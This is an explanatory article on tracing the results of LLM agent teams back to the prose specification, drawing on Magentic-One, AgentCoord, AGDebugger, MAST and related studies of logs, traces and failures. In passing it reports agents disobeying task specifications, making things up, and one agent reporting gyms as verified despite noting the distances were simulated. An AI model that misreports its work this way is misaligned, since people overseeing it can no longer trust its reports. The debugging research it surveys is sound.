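# Tracing the Output of LLM Agent Teams Back to the Specification

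## Agent teams, specifications and records of a run

An agent team is a set of programs, most of them running on large language models, that divide a task and pass messages or intermediate products to one another until they reach a result. People direct these teams in ordinary prose that states a goal, describes roles and sometimes lays out the steps. When the result is wrong or odd, the person who wrote the prose needs to find which part of it led to that result. Software engineers have a related practice, requirements traceability, in which they keep links in both directions between each requirement and the parts of the product that serve it. The user of an agent team mostly has to find such links after the run, which may have produced thousands of words that nobody has read.

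An agent is a language model that acts in steps, with its own instructions and often with tools and a memory. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's engineering post about Claude's research feature, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In many teams, one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns steps to the others. A run is one execution of the team, from the goal to the final output.

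### Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a general-purpose team from Microsoft Research with five members. The Orchestrator directs the work, WebSurfer operates a web browser, FileSurfer opens and reads local files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs programs and shell commands. ComputerTerminal, which some later work calls the Executor, contains no language model, so an error message from it can be traced to the code or the machine, never to a role description that an agent misread.

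The Orchestrator begins a run by filling in a "task ledger" with facts from the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then reads the descriptions of its teammates and writes a step-by-step plan in plain language that names an agent for each step. After that it works in a loop, answering five questions on each pass: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. The answer to the last question becomes the message that WebSurfer or Coder receives.

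A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the count passes two, the Orchestrator reviews what went wrong and rewrites the plan, and every agent clears its context. This matters for tracing a result because an instruction from before the reset can still affect a later step, but mostly through what the Orchestrator carried over into the ledger.

Several studies of agent teams draw their tasks from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 466 questions that have short, checkable answers and typically require web browsing, file reading or other tools. One question asks how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season. The answer is 519. When Epperson, Fourney and colleagues gave this question to Magentic-One in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the team exchanged 71 messages and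 got it wrong.

### The specification and its two layers

The specification is all the text that directs the team: the goal, the plan, the role descriptions, the instructions for each step, and the system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before any message. A clause is the smallest part of a specification that someone can link a result to, usually one instruction.

*AgentCoord* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for designing agent teams and defines useful terms for these parts, based on a survey of 25 papers and seven open-source projects. A plan outline breaks the goal into a sequence of tasks, each of which takes certain "key objects" as input and produces another. An action is the smallest observable unit of an agent's behaviour, and an instruction tells an agent what to do or how to do it. An action and its instruction are the natural starting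 point for tracing.

Part of the specification, the user's layer, exists before the run starts. The user writes the goal, and the user or the system's developer writes the roles and system prompts. In a packaged product, the user may have typed only one sentence of this layer. The agents write the rest, the agents' layer, for one another while they work. In Magentic-One, the agents' layer consists of the Orchestrator's plan and every instruction it sends. No person wrote that text, and often no person reads it, but it steers the run. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with one that only picked the next speaker, without ledgers, a plan or explicit instructions, performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%.

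Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which documents an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes a team in which each member works from both layers. One session acts as team lead and starts the others. Every teammate loads CLAUDE.md, the project file in which users keep standing instructions, and receives a "spawn prompt" written by the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. When a user tells the lead in passing to leave the tests alone, a teammate learns of this only if the lead includes it in the spawn prompt or a later message. A teammate that rewrites the tests may therefore never have received the instruction, however clearly the user worded it.

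A fault can be in either layer. Fourney and colleagues found one in the user's layer when they ran their agent team on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The task descriptions called one site Reddit, but it was a forum running on different software, Postmill, and filled with Reddit data. The agents complained that they were on the wrong website. The word "Reddit" in the task caused the problem, and the researchers dealt with it by adding a sentence to the prompt that explained what the site was.

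Anthropic ran into the opposite case while building its research system. The lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The faulty clause was in the agents' layer, but correcting it would have helped only that run, because the lead writes new instructions every time. The engineers therefore changed the user's layer, telling the lead to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. So the clause that caused a result and the clause worth changing can be in different layers.

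### Logs and traces

Finding either clause requires a record of the run. The simplest is a log, a text record in chronological order. The five Microsoft developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed printed every message between agents to the console, saved the output as one text file, and read it afterwards. The log for the baseball question above was 6,368 words long.

Besides being long, logs can be hard to interpret. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, and its *Observability primer* points out that log entries usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. In AutoGen, the framework Magentic-One is built on, agents can also write "thoughts" that appear only in the log. A reader could easily assume that the other agents received these thoughts, when none of them did.

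A trace is a structured record in which each step has an identity, inputs, outputs and a place among the other steps. OpenTelemetry calls a recorded step a span, and spans nest inside one another. *Tracing*, a documentation page for OpenAI's agent platform, describes a real run that lasted 1 minute 37 seconds. A root agent started two subagents, whose work partly overlapped. The trace contains three agent spans, 11 spans for model responses and 10 for tool calls. Each response is nested under the agent that produced it, even when steps overlapped. A user can open an agent's span to read the agent's instructions, if the system recorded them, or open a response to see the model's input and output.

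Nesting shows which agent started which, but not which text shaped which result. To record that, some systems also build a provenance graph, whose edges connect the steps and products of a run and show how one led to another. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), for example, is a design that records agents' prompts, responses and decisions in this way, because an error can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input.

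### Four kinds of link

A line on a screen linking a result to an instruction can mean different things depending on where it came from. In the demonstration task in *AgentCoord*, for example, a team of agents writes a novel about the awakening of artificial intelligence. Suppose the plan has one step for drawing up a character list and a later one for developing the plot, and the finished plot contains a character the user never wanted.

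A declared link is a connection that the specification itself states. In AgentCoord, every planned action has a field called "Important Input", which lists the earlier results or objects that matter for it. When the user selects a result, the interface draws lines to the other results in that field. For example, if the plotting step includes the character list in this field, the plot has a declared link to the list. The link shows only what the plan intended, since the agent may never have received the list or may have ignored it. Even that intention should be interpreted with care, because a language model drafts the strategy, including this field, and the user then edits it. Research on scientific workflows has an older name for this kind of information. *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) calls it prospective provenance, a recipe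 for future executions, and distinguishes it from retrospective provenance, which covers what happened in past ones.

A recorded link comes from the run itself. The trace shows the text of the character list in the input to the model response that produced the plot. In the OpenAI example, the user's message appears in the input to the root agent's first response, and the calls that start the two subagents appear in its output. A recorded link shows that the model received the text at that step. If a complete record of the input lacks the list, the list cannot have directly affected that step. But one input may contain dozens of clauses, all with equally solid recorded links to the output, and the record does not show which of them affected it.

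An inferred link is a proposed explanation that a model or an algorithm draws from the trace, for example that the unwanted character came from an instruction to "add an outsider's point of view". Developers often make such inferences by hand. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners who had to work out for themselves which agent operations served which step of the plan. Their diagnosis tool, DiLLS, uses a language model to do this matching.

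The right inference also depends on the question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. An auditor who asks why the agent cancelled should be pointed to the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while one who asks where the agent got the reservation number should be pointed to the customer's original request. On the paper's benchmark, which pairs each question with one source step, its system picked the annotated step 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the strongest frontier model tested for comparison. An inferred link is therefore a good place to look first, but on this evidence it is wrong about one time in three. A correct answer on such a benchmark means that the system agreed with an annotation that people had checked, which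 does not prove that the step caused the action.

A tested link comes from changing the suspected cause, running the team again, and checking whether the result changes. AGDebugger, built by Epperson and colleagues, lets a user return to an earlier message, edit it, and continue the run from there. A new run that starts from a saved point is called a fork. *DoVer* (2025) describes an automated version that generates a hypothesis about a failure, edits one of the orchestrator's messages accordingly, and replays the run. If the user deletes the instruction about an outsider's point of view and the character disappears, that is better evidence than any of the other links provides.

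It is still only evidence about that message in that run. Anthropic found that agents take different paths even with identical prompts, so the character might have disappeared anyway. Several reruns with the instruction and several without it would give much better evidence than one of each. DoVer also edits only the orchestrator's messages, so when it confirms a hypothesis, the cause it confirms is in the agents' layer. It doesn't show which of the user's clauses led the orchestrator to write that message.

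The path from a result back to the user's own words often runs through several links of different kinds. For example, the link from a plot to a delegated instruction may be recorded, or even tested, but if the link from that instruction to a sentence in the user's goal is a model's guess, then the whole path is a guess.

### Which clause to change

The practical purpose of tracing is to find which clause to change in order to change a given sentence, file or action. One of the experts Pan and colleagues interviewed said that as their own strategy grew more complex, it became hard to keep a clear connection between a specific result and the part of the strategy behind it.

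Tracing an output back to the specification is different from explaining how the model produced it internally. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal process by examining a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while running). *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas agent failures build up over long runs. Many users also can't apply these methods because they reach the model only through a company's interface and never see its weights, though they can edit a sentence in a prompt.

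The two kinds of inquiry share some tools. The attribution system of Liu and colleagues examines the internals of small open models to measure how sensitive they are to each piece of the run's history, and uses the results to guess what mattered to the larger model that acted. But the system produces a ranking of visible steps, which Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish from a causal account of the acting model's computation.

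Better explanations of single models, even where they are available, may not answer the practical question. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that the behaviour of a whole system does not reduce to the sum of explanations of its components. This is more an argument than a finding, but Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with it in *From Features to Actions*. Methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction gave stable rankings on ordinary one-shot predictions but could not reliably diagnose failures in agent runs. Grading the trace against a rubric did locate the failures. One fault, in which an agent loses track of the current state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. Grading still does not trace a failure to a clause in the specification, since an agent can lose track of its task even when its instructions are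 good.

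## Why a plain-text log hides which instruction produced a result

A plain-text log of an agent team takes a long time to read. Besides the baseball run, whose log has 6,368 words, Epperson and colleagues studied a second run in which Magentic-One gave a wrong answer. The question asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east (the correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu), and the log has 90 messages and 7,230 words. At an assumed 240 words a minute, a speed that suits ordinary prose, reading the first log once takes about 27 minutes and the second about 30. Program output and text copied from web pages probably take longer to read.

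Six people looked for the errors in these runs. They had 15 minutes for each and spent about 10 of those reading before they tried to change anything. At the same assumed speed, a person reads about 2,400 words in 10 minutes, roughly a third of either log, so they probably skimmed or skipped much of the text.

Many logs are far longer. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 200 logs that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read failed runs in full, but dropped seven logs of over 200,000 characters because they believed neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

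Still, someone could read the whole baseball log and not know which instruction to change. Some of the reasons come from interviews that four groups of researchers held before building their tools. Three of the tools are AgentCoord, AGDebugger and DiLLS. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth, which is for people with varying knowledge of AI.

| Interviews by | Tool | People | Roles |
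|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | AgentCoord | 8 | 2 language-processing researchers, 2 developers, 4 general users |
| Epperson and colleagues | AGDebugger | 5 | 3 research scientists, 1 software engineer, 1 engineering manager, all at Microsoft |
| Sheng and colleagues | DiLLS | 8 | 1 start-up founder, 2 product developers, 5 PhD students |
| Wang, Koh and colleagues | XAgen | 12 | 7 developers, 1 engineering manager, 2 research scientists, 2 domain experts |

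The 33 interviewees mostly had technical backgrounds, and all of them spoke to researchers who planned to build a tool. The interviews are good evidence that certain difficulties exist, but weak evidence of how common those difficulties are.

### Order by time instead of by purpose

Someone trying to explain a result would rather read a log grouped by purpose than in chronological order. For a novel, for example, they would read every step that went into the character list, then every step that went into the plot.

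A PhD student whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed gave the example of several agents analysing a CT report. The student said that looking at a single agent's step can mislead, because a later step may make up for an earlier failure. The log also doesn't group steps that belong together, so one may be at the beginning and a very similar one in the middle. Three of the eight interviewees took notes and reorganised the material as they read, and two of those three reconstructed the plan this way.

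Wang, Wen and colleagues measured the distance between a fault and its visible effect. They had Anthropic's model Claude read 95 failed runs and mark the earliest fault that led to the failure and the step where the failure appeared. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures. In those, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to failure was 67% of the run. For Magentic-One, the median distance was 18 steps. No person has repeated the annotation, so the figures are approximate, although Claude's choice was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. Someone who reads backwards from the wrong answer will usually go through a lot of sensible-looking work before reaching the fault.

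Parallel work makes the order of log entries even less helpful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a system splits work into branches, an error from one branch may seem to have started in another, where someone first noticed it, unless the records show which branch started which.

### Plans that change midway

The Microsoft developers described a familiar failure in which the agents propose a reasonable plan and carry out the first few steps correctly, then get stuck on one step, which disrupts everything after it. Once Magentic-One's Orchestrator has rewritten its plan, the log contains two or more plans, and the reader has to work out which one was in force when a given agent acted. One practitioner in the DiLLS interviews sometimes wanted to see how all the plans had changed and sometimes only the operations under one of them. Getting either view from a chronological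 text log takes a lot of scrolling.

The newest plan directed the final steps, but it may not contain the instruction responsible for the result. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the agent team responded to trouble, usually by retrying or replanning. None of these responses completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused a loop, and the loop came back in another form.

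Who&When's original annotators marked a "decisive" mistake in each run. In 37 of the 88 runs from that collection, Claude placed the origin earlier than that mistake, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it. A person reading the log could easily correct the later instruction and leave the assumption in place.

### Intentions that nobody wrote down

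A plain-text log can leave out some of what the reader needs. One of the two product developers in the DiLLS interviews often had to infer whether the agents had carried out the planned actions, because the log did not record this. The other described a stock-analysis team that was supposed to gather news to judge market sentiment, fetch past prices to find trends, and then combine the two. This developer could make sense of the individual steps only if the whole sequence was right. A log of such a run would contain the searches and the prices, but the developer would have to judge whether each search had served its purpose.

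Two of the PhD students distinguished steps that could not help with the task, and so should never have run, from sensible steps that hit an error. This distinction matters when choosing which clause to change, because a pointless step suggests a problem in the plan, while a sensible step that failed suggests a problem in its own instruction or in a tool. A pointless step can finish without an error message, so searching the log for "error" may not find it. One of the XAgen interviewees similarly complained that even when something is wrong, "the agents are very good at just going through".

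The cause may also be a missing instruction. Pan and colleagues give the example of a strategy in which a pharmaceutical chemist, a patent agent and a clinical research scientist draft a patent application together. The strategy doesn't specify who is mainly responsible for the drafting or how the three should combine their opinions. If the application turns out to be a patchwork, the log will show three agents doing roughly what they were instructed to do. The people Pan and colleagues interviewed tended to notice such gaps only after an unexpected result, and then added more instructions.

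### Instructions in one place, results in another

After several rounds of these additions, one general user said, the strategy could be "lengthy and messy to read", and another said it sometimes contradicted itself. When two clauses conflict, a person who finds only one of them in the log may think the agent ignored its instructions when it actually followed the other clause.

The text to be compared is also spread out. The participants, who had written their strategies with existing tools, had to consult the strategy, the agent descriptions, the agents' inputs and outputs, and the intermediate products. Six of the eight found the amount of text overwhelming. One general user switched between texts by hand, and another sometimes forgot where to look. One of the two developers struggled to link results to the strategy as it grew, which matters because complicated strategies most need checking.

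The five developers at Microsoft saved the messages in a text file, but the system prompts and tools were part of each agent's configuration. Four of them said that changing this configuration was slow. To test a change, they had to start the run over, and because the same error might not happen again, they needed several runs before they could trust a fix.

Sometimes the knowledge is also divided between people. One XAgen interviewee relied on domain experts, such as specialists in search-engine optimisation, to judge results by hand. Those experts may be the first to notice a wrong result, but all 12 interviewees described a steep learning curve with the existing interfaces and logs. One estimated that a newcomer would need a week to install and learn the system.

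### Many clauses and many outputs

Even with every document open on one screen, a reader would have trouble tracing results to instructions, because clauses and outputs rarely correspond one to one. A role description can influence everything an agent writes, and one bad decision in a plan can damage several products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates this with a planning error that links four visible defects. Someone who goes through a log defect by defect might write four corrections when one would be enough.

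One output may also depend on the goal, the plan, several role descriptions and a chain of delegated instructions. One XAgen interviewee, discussing a loop of three agents, asked what credit each agent should get for the task and said nobody yet knew. Another imagined five interacting agents, of which only two made the change while the rest were "just checking around". All five agents have the same kind of entry in a log, and an agent that only checks may well write more than an agent that makes the change.

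A failure may also have more than one cause. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. A reader who stops at the first plausible explanation could fix one faulty clause and still get a wrong answer.

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on examples, then marked the earliest point in each failed run where someone could usefully intervene. All three picked the same point in 73.88% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.90%. This suggests that trained readers can usually find a defensible place to start, although in about a quarter of cases at least one of them chose a different point.

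### How often the specification is at fault

Tracing a result back to the specification assumes that some part of the specification is responsible for it. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 modes in three categories. In the April 2025 version, "specification issues" account for 41.8% of the failures, "inter-agent misalignment" for 36.9% and "task verification" for 21.3%.

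MAST classes about two in five failures as "specification issues", but badly written specifications did not necessarily cause them. The largest item in the category is agents repeating steps, at 17.1% of failures. Not knowing when to stop adds 9.8%, and losing the conversation history adds 3.3%. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.0% and disobeying a role description for 0.5%, though the instructions may have been clear in both cases. By 2026, MAST called the category "system design issues", which is a better name.

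To build the taxonomy, annotators read more than 150 logs from five systems and grouped the failures they found. Three annotators then labelled the same logs independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the first five logs, kappa was only 0.24, so even experienced people reading the same text disagreed about what had gone wrong. After three rounds of discussion and rewritten definitions, it reached 0.88. The researchers also built an LLM judge (a language model used for grading) on OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.77 against the human experts.

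The teams in that study ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now well out of date. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) updated the work by applying MAST to 310 runs in which newer models diagnosed computer outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Agents often disobeyed the task specification in successful runs too, for example by ignoring a required format or order but still finding the right cause of the outage. A disobeyed instruction in the log of a failed run is therefore not necessarily the reason it failed.

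The proportions also depend on how the team is organised. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used the Magentic-One framework and varied how its agents could consult a stronger model. On a set of software-repair tasks, verification problems were the main failure in 86% of failed runs without an adviser. With a learned schedule of consultations, that share fell to 34%, and agents ignoring advice became the main failure in 58%. A single percentage for "specification failures" is unlikely to hold across teams that differ this much.

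Wang, Wen and colleagues come closest to answering the question directly, because they looked for the origin of each failure as well as its symptoms. The brief was defective in only 4 of their 95 runs. Yet 49 runs showed the MAST symptom of disobeying the task specification, and most of those began with a wrong decision or something an agent had made up. Defective briefs are probably more common in everyday use, since most of the tasks were benchmark questions, which are more precise than what people usually type.

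The agents' layer of the specification looks much worse. In 10 runs, all from one type of team, a manager agent gave the others a garbled or different version of the task. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a rule for stopping. On this evidence, tracing a failure to written directions will often succeed, but agents will usually have written those directions.

Some failures aren't caused by any instruction, so a search for the responsible one has to allow for finding none. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes an agent that keeps repeating a failed tool call. If the agent is ignoring the error message, a better instruction or a limit on retries might help. But the symptom looks the same when the request is valid and the outside service has changed, and then no rewording of the agent's role will fix it. Of the paper's 1,196 failures,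 all collected from public GitHub projects, 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST, though public bug reports probably contain more broken tools and services than a typical user would meet.

### What plain logs do well

Despite these faults, a plain log has advantages. It keeps whatever the program printed, anyone can search it, and no one has yet decided which parts matter. For example, while studying Magentic-One runs from the Who&When collection, Wang, Wen and colleagues kept seeing the same ending, so they ran a text search over all the raw logs. They found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and stopped the Orchestrator. In 25 of those, the script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

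In 21 of those 25 runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the Orchestrator, most often WebSurfer. Anyone trying to trace the final answer back to an instruction to WebSurfer would have been looking for a connection that did not exist. The raw text contained the error message, but the labels had no way to record this kind of failure, so a diagram built from them would have left it out too.

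Logs also preserve evidence that the agents neglected. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and the agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A summary might well repeat that the gyms were verified, but a text search of the log for "simulated" would find the problem in seconds.

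People can also describe errors well with little more than the messages. In the AGDebugger study, participants did equally well with the full tool and with a reduced version that let them read the messages but not edit them or see an overview.

A log contains only what the program wrote to it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. For example, the text files that the Microsoft developers saved contained the messages between agents, with senders, recipients and the text that models and tools had generated. A system prompt is not a message between agents, so a search of such a file can miss the instruction that the reader is trying to find.

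## Dividing the specification into steps that results can be linked to

An interface can link a result to an instruction only if it stores the instruction as a separate item. If a developer keeps an 800-word role description as one block of text, the interface can link a result only to the whole block. AgentCoord (2024) was an early attempt to solve this problem. Interviewees had told Pan and colleagues that it was hard to match results with parts of a strategy, so the researchers made help with this one of their four design requirements. Much of their solution is a fixed structure that the system gives the strategy before the run and that the results later share.

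### The parts of a strategy

A strategy in AgentCoord consists of a plan outline made up of tasks, the key objects that pass between tasks (such as a character list or a plot), and agents whose actions each follow an instruction.

The user types a goal, such as writing a novel about artificial intelligence, and chooses a pool of candidate agents called the "agent board". A language model then drafts the strategy in three stages.

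| Stage | What the model produces | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plan outline | A sequence of tasks, P | P = LLM(g, I, prompt₁) |
| Agent assignment | A team for each task, Aᵢ | Aᵢ = LLM(g, tᵢ, AB, prompt₂) |
| Task process | A list of actions for each task, Sᵢ | Sᵢ = LLM(g, tᵢ, Aᵢ, prompt₃) |

LLM(...) is the model's output for the inputs in brackets, g is the goal, I is the set of key objects the user supplies at the start, tᵢ is task i, and AB is the agent board. The three prompts tell the model to act as a plan designer, a manager and a coordinator.

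In the first stage, the model gives each task a name, a description, a list of input objects and one output object. In the second, it works out which abilities the task needs and reads the agents' profiles to find a suitable team. In the third, it writes the actions, each with four fields:

- **Agent name:** the agent that performs the action.
- **Instruction:** what the agent should do, or how.
- **Interaction type:** "propose", "critique", "improve" or "finalize".
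- **Important input:** earlier key objects or results of other actions that matter for this one.

The agent name and the instruction would be enough to run an action. Pan and colleagues added the other two fields to make the relationships between actions clearer.

The formulas also show that the goal is an input to all three stages, so one careless phrase in it can affect the tasks, the teams and the instructions. Tracing these effects will be difficult because no field records which words of the goal led to which task. A user can trace an instruction to its task and then to the goal as a whole, but not to a particular phrase in the goal.

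Another difficulty is that the model writes every instruction before any agent has run. When it drafts the actions for writing the story, the character list that the task takes as input is only a name. The model can instruct an agent to use the characters on the list but can't specify who they are.

Users can edit tasks and instructions by hand or ask the model for alternatives. They can also change the teams, guided by a heat map of the model's scores for each agent on relevant abilities. In the novel example, the user wants some romance in the themes and adds a poet to the team that chooses them. If the finished novel were too sentimental, the user might need to remove the poet from that team, even if every instruction looked reasonable.

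### From a result back to the strategy

AgentCoord has separate views for the plan outline, the agent board, the task process and the results. The plan outline has tasks on one side and key objects on the other. Green lines connect a task to its inputs, and an orange line connects it to its output. The task process view summarises each task in a sentence that highlights its inputs and output in the same colours. It also has a colour for each interaction type.

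The result view repeats these designs, so a user who has built a strategy already knows how to read its results. Long texts stay folded until the user clicks them. Selecting a result shows the matching part of the strategy in the other views, and lines connect the result to earlier results that may have influenced it.

These lines are declared links, taken from the "Important Input" field, and Pan and colleagues call the connections only potential dependencies. The paper lists what the model receives in each drafting stage, but it doesn't specify what text an agent receives when it acts. If the software passes on exactly the listed items, the lines match what the agent read. If it passes on the whole history of the task, an unlisted result could have influenced the agent without a line showing it. The display doesn't show which case applies, so a missing line doesn't rule out an influence.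 Only a recorded link, taken from the agent's actual input, could settle whether the agent received a given result.

The link from a result to its own action is more reliable, because the agent produced the result by performing that action. But this link identifies only the instruction as a whole, and any of its words could be responsible for the result.

### Example: a story without its characters

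Pan and colleagues report a fault that this kind of tracing could help diagnose. In one of the systems they compared with AgentCoord, results often lacked something the strategy called for. For example, the final story might leave out the main characters that agents had chosen in an earlier step. AgentCoord's results had such problems too, but its users could usually find the cause and adjust the strategy.

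The paper doesn't follow a particular case from start to finish. In the illustration below, the interface and the general plan come from the paper. So do the agents Isabella, a science fiction writer who leads the writing, and Carlos, who helps review it. The characters, the instructions and the faulty strategy are invented.

Suppose an early task produces a character list with an engineer called Mara and her brother Teo. A later task develops the plot, and the last task turns the plot into a story through four actions:

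| Action | Agent | Type | Instruction | Important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isabella | propose | Write a first draft that follows the plot | Plot |
| 2 | Carlos | critique | Point out where the draft is dull | Result of action 1 |
| 3 | Isabella | improve | Make the draft more vivid | Results of actions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Isabella | finalize | Deliver the finished story | Result of action 3 |

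Neither Mara nor Teo appears in the finished story. An omission is awkward to trace because there is no faulty sentence to start from, so the user selects the whole story, the result of action 4. A line links it to the result of action 3, and more lines link that to the results of actions 1 and 2. The user expands these and finds that Mara and Teo are missing even from the first draft, so the later actions failed to add them rather than removing them.

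Action 1 has a line to the plot but none to the character list. The plot mentions only "an engineer and her brother", so an agent working from the plot alone would have had to make up their names and personalities. The user now checks the plan outline and finds a green line connecting the character list to the writing task. The list was therefore an input to the task, but none of the task's actions mentions it. The instruction for action 1 needs changing, and could become "Write a first draft that follows the plot and uses the people on the character list, with their names".

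Other findings would lead to other changes. If the green line were missing, the user would click on the task and add the list to its inputs. If Mara and Teo were in the first draft but not the revised one, the user would add "keep Mara and Teo" to the instruction to make the draft more vivid.

If action 1 already named the character list as an important input, the lines would not help any further. The agent either never received the list or ignored it.

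In this example, the user reaches the diagnosis mostly by reading the drafts. The lines reduce the reading to six texts: the four results, the plot and the character list. The diagnosis is still a hypothesis until the user runs the changed strategy and sees whether Mara and Teo come back.

### How 12 users rated the design

Pan and colleagues tested AgentCoord with 12 people aged 23 to 28 from a local university. All had used ChatGPT, but only four had used a multi-agent system or framework. Each person designed strategies in AgentCoord, in AutoAgents with a simple text editor, and in AutoGen's group chat mode, where the user works out a strategy in conversation with a planner agent. The order of the three systems varied between participants. AutoAgents and AutoGen printed their results to a text terminal.

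For each system, participants chose a goal, such as a tutorial on bubble sort for children. They had to judge the strategy that the system generated, improve at least three aspects of it, run it, analyse the results, and then make at least one more improvement to the strategy based on what they saw.

In the questionnaire, participants rated whether the result view "facilitates the analysis of the execution result". One gave it 3 out of 5, eight gave it 4 and three gave it 5, for an average of 4.17. This is a good score but the second lowest of the 11 items. The lowest, for exploring alternative task processes, has a printed average of 4.09, but the scores shown beside it also average 4.17, so the two may be tied. The structure itself averaged 4.75 for being expressive and easy to understand.

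Participants also compared the three systems directly and rated AgentCoord highest for analysing results, understanding strategies, exploring them and satisfaction with the final result. One participant described repeatedly searching the terminal output to work out how results depended on earlier steps. In AgentCoord, the same participant liked to start from a task's final result and follow the lines back to look for possible improvements.

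These ratings show that people liked the display, but nobody measured whether it led them to the right instruction. The researchers didn't plant faults with known causes, and they gave no count to support their statement that users "usually" traced missing content successfully. Participants could probably guess which system the researchers had built. The alternatives lacked AgentCoord's colours, folding and structured strategies as well as its lines, so the comparison can't show how much the lines contributed.

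All three systems ran on GPT-4, which is long out of date, and a current model might lose characters less often. AgentCoord also handles only text, so a team in which one agent writes a story and another illustrates it would need key objects that can hold pictures. Pan and colleagues leave this to future work.

### How finely to divide

AgentCoord divides a strategy into single actions, but an instruction can still contain several clauses. "Write a vivid draft of about 2,000 words that follows the plot" contains at least three. If the draft is too long, a user who has found this instruction will see what to change without a link to the specific clause. With a 60-line instruction, the user would need that link.

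Finer division gives the user more candidates to test when looking for a cause, though. Suppose a plan has five tasks with four actions each, and one six-clause instruction per action. Testing each candidate with five reruns would take 100 runs for the 20 instructions, or 600 for the 120 clauses. It makes more sense to find the instruction first and divide it only if the cause is still unclear.

Participants' behavior in the AgentCoord study fits this approach. They generally explored alternatives for the plan outline more than for the actions. One explained that they wanted to see more possibilities for the overall plan but usually preferred to edit the details directly. Some still found that the action descriptions had a lot of text, and one wanted a summary of each instruction.

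Another option is to divide the run and leave the specification whole. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents that creates a task for each user request. It splits each task into cards, one for each subtask or sub-agent, which users can open to see individual actions. This works without a structured plan, but if one request contains several demands, the cards alone don't show which demand led to which subtask.

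Some clauses don't belong to any one step. A request for a friendly tone, for example, applies to everything the agents write, so a step-by-step plan either repeats it everywhere or leaves it out. An interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) handles such clauses better because it lists requirements and assumptions separately, each with a short explanation. Selecting one highlights the relevant trace passage and screenshot, and the links also work in reverse. A user can quickly check whether the run met a requirement, but the requirement didn't necessarily cause the linked passage.

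Agents also plan at more than one level of detail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed records of developers working with coding agents. In 535 sessions, the agent both filled in a structured task list and described its plans in prose. The F1 score for agreement between the two was only 0.275, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in terms close to the user's request. They wrote the prose plans later, after reading some code, and described the next few steps in terms of that code.

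An interface that shows only one of these plans will therefore miss much of the other. The task list is probably a better place to look for a link to the user's words, while the later prose is probably better for finding the reason behind a particular edit. A reasonable design would keep both, with the smaller steps under the larger ones where they match, and list clauses that apply throughout the run separately.

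### Chat, structured text or code

The three systems in Pan and colleagues' study had different amounts of structure, and their results went wrong in different ways. In AutoGen's group chat, users could describe a strategy however they liked, but the format kept changing as they revised the strategy. Runs often differed from what users expected and sometimes entered an infinite loop. Results are hard to trace in such a system because the strategy may be spread over several messages, with no stable part to link them to.

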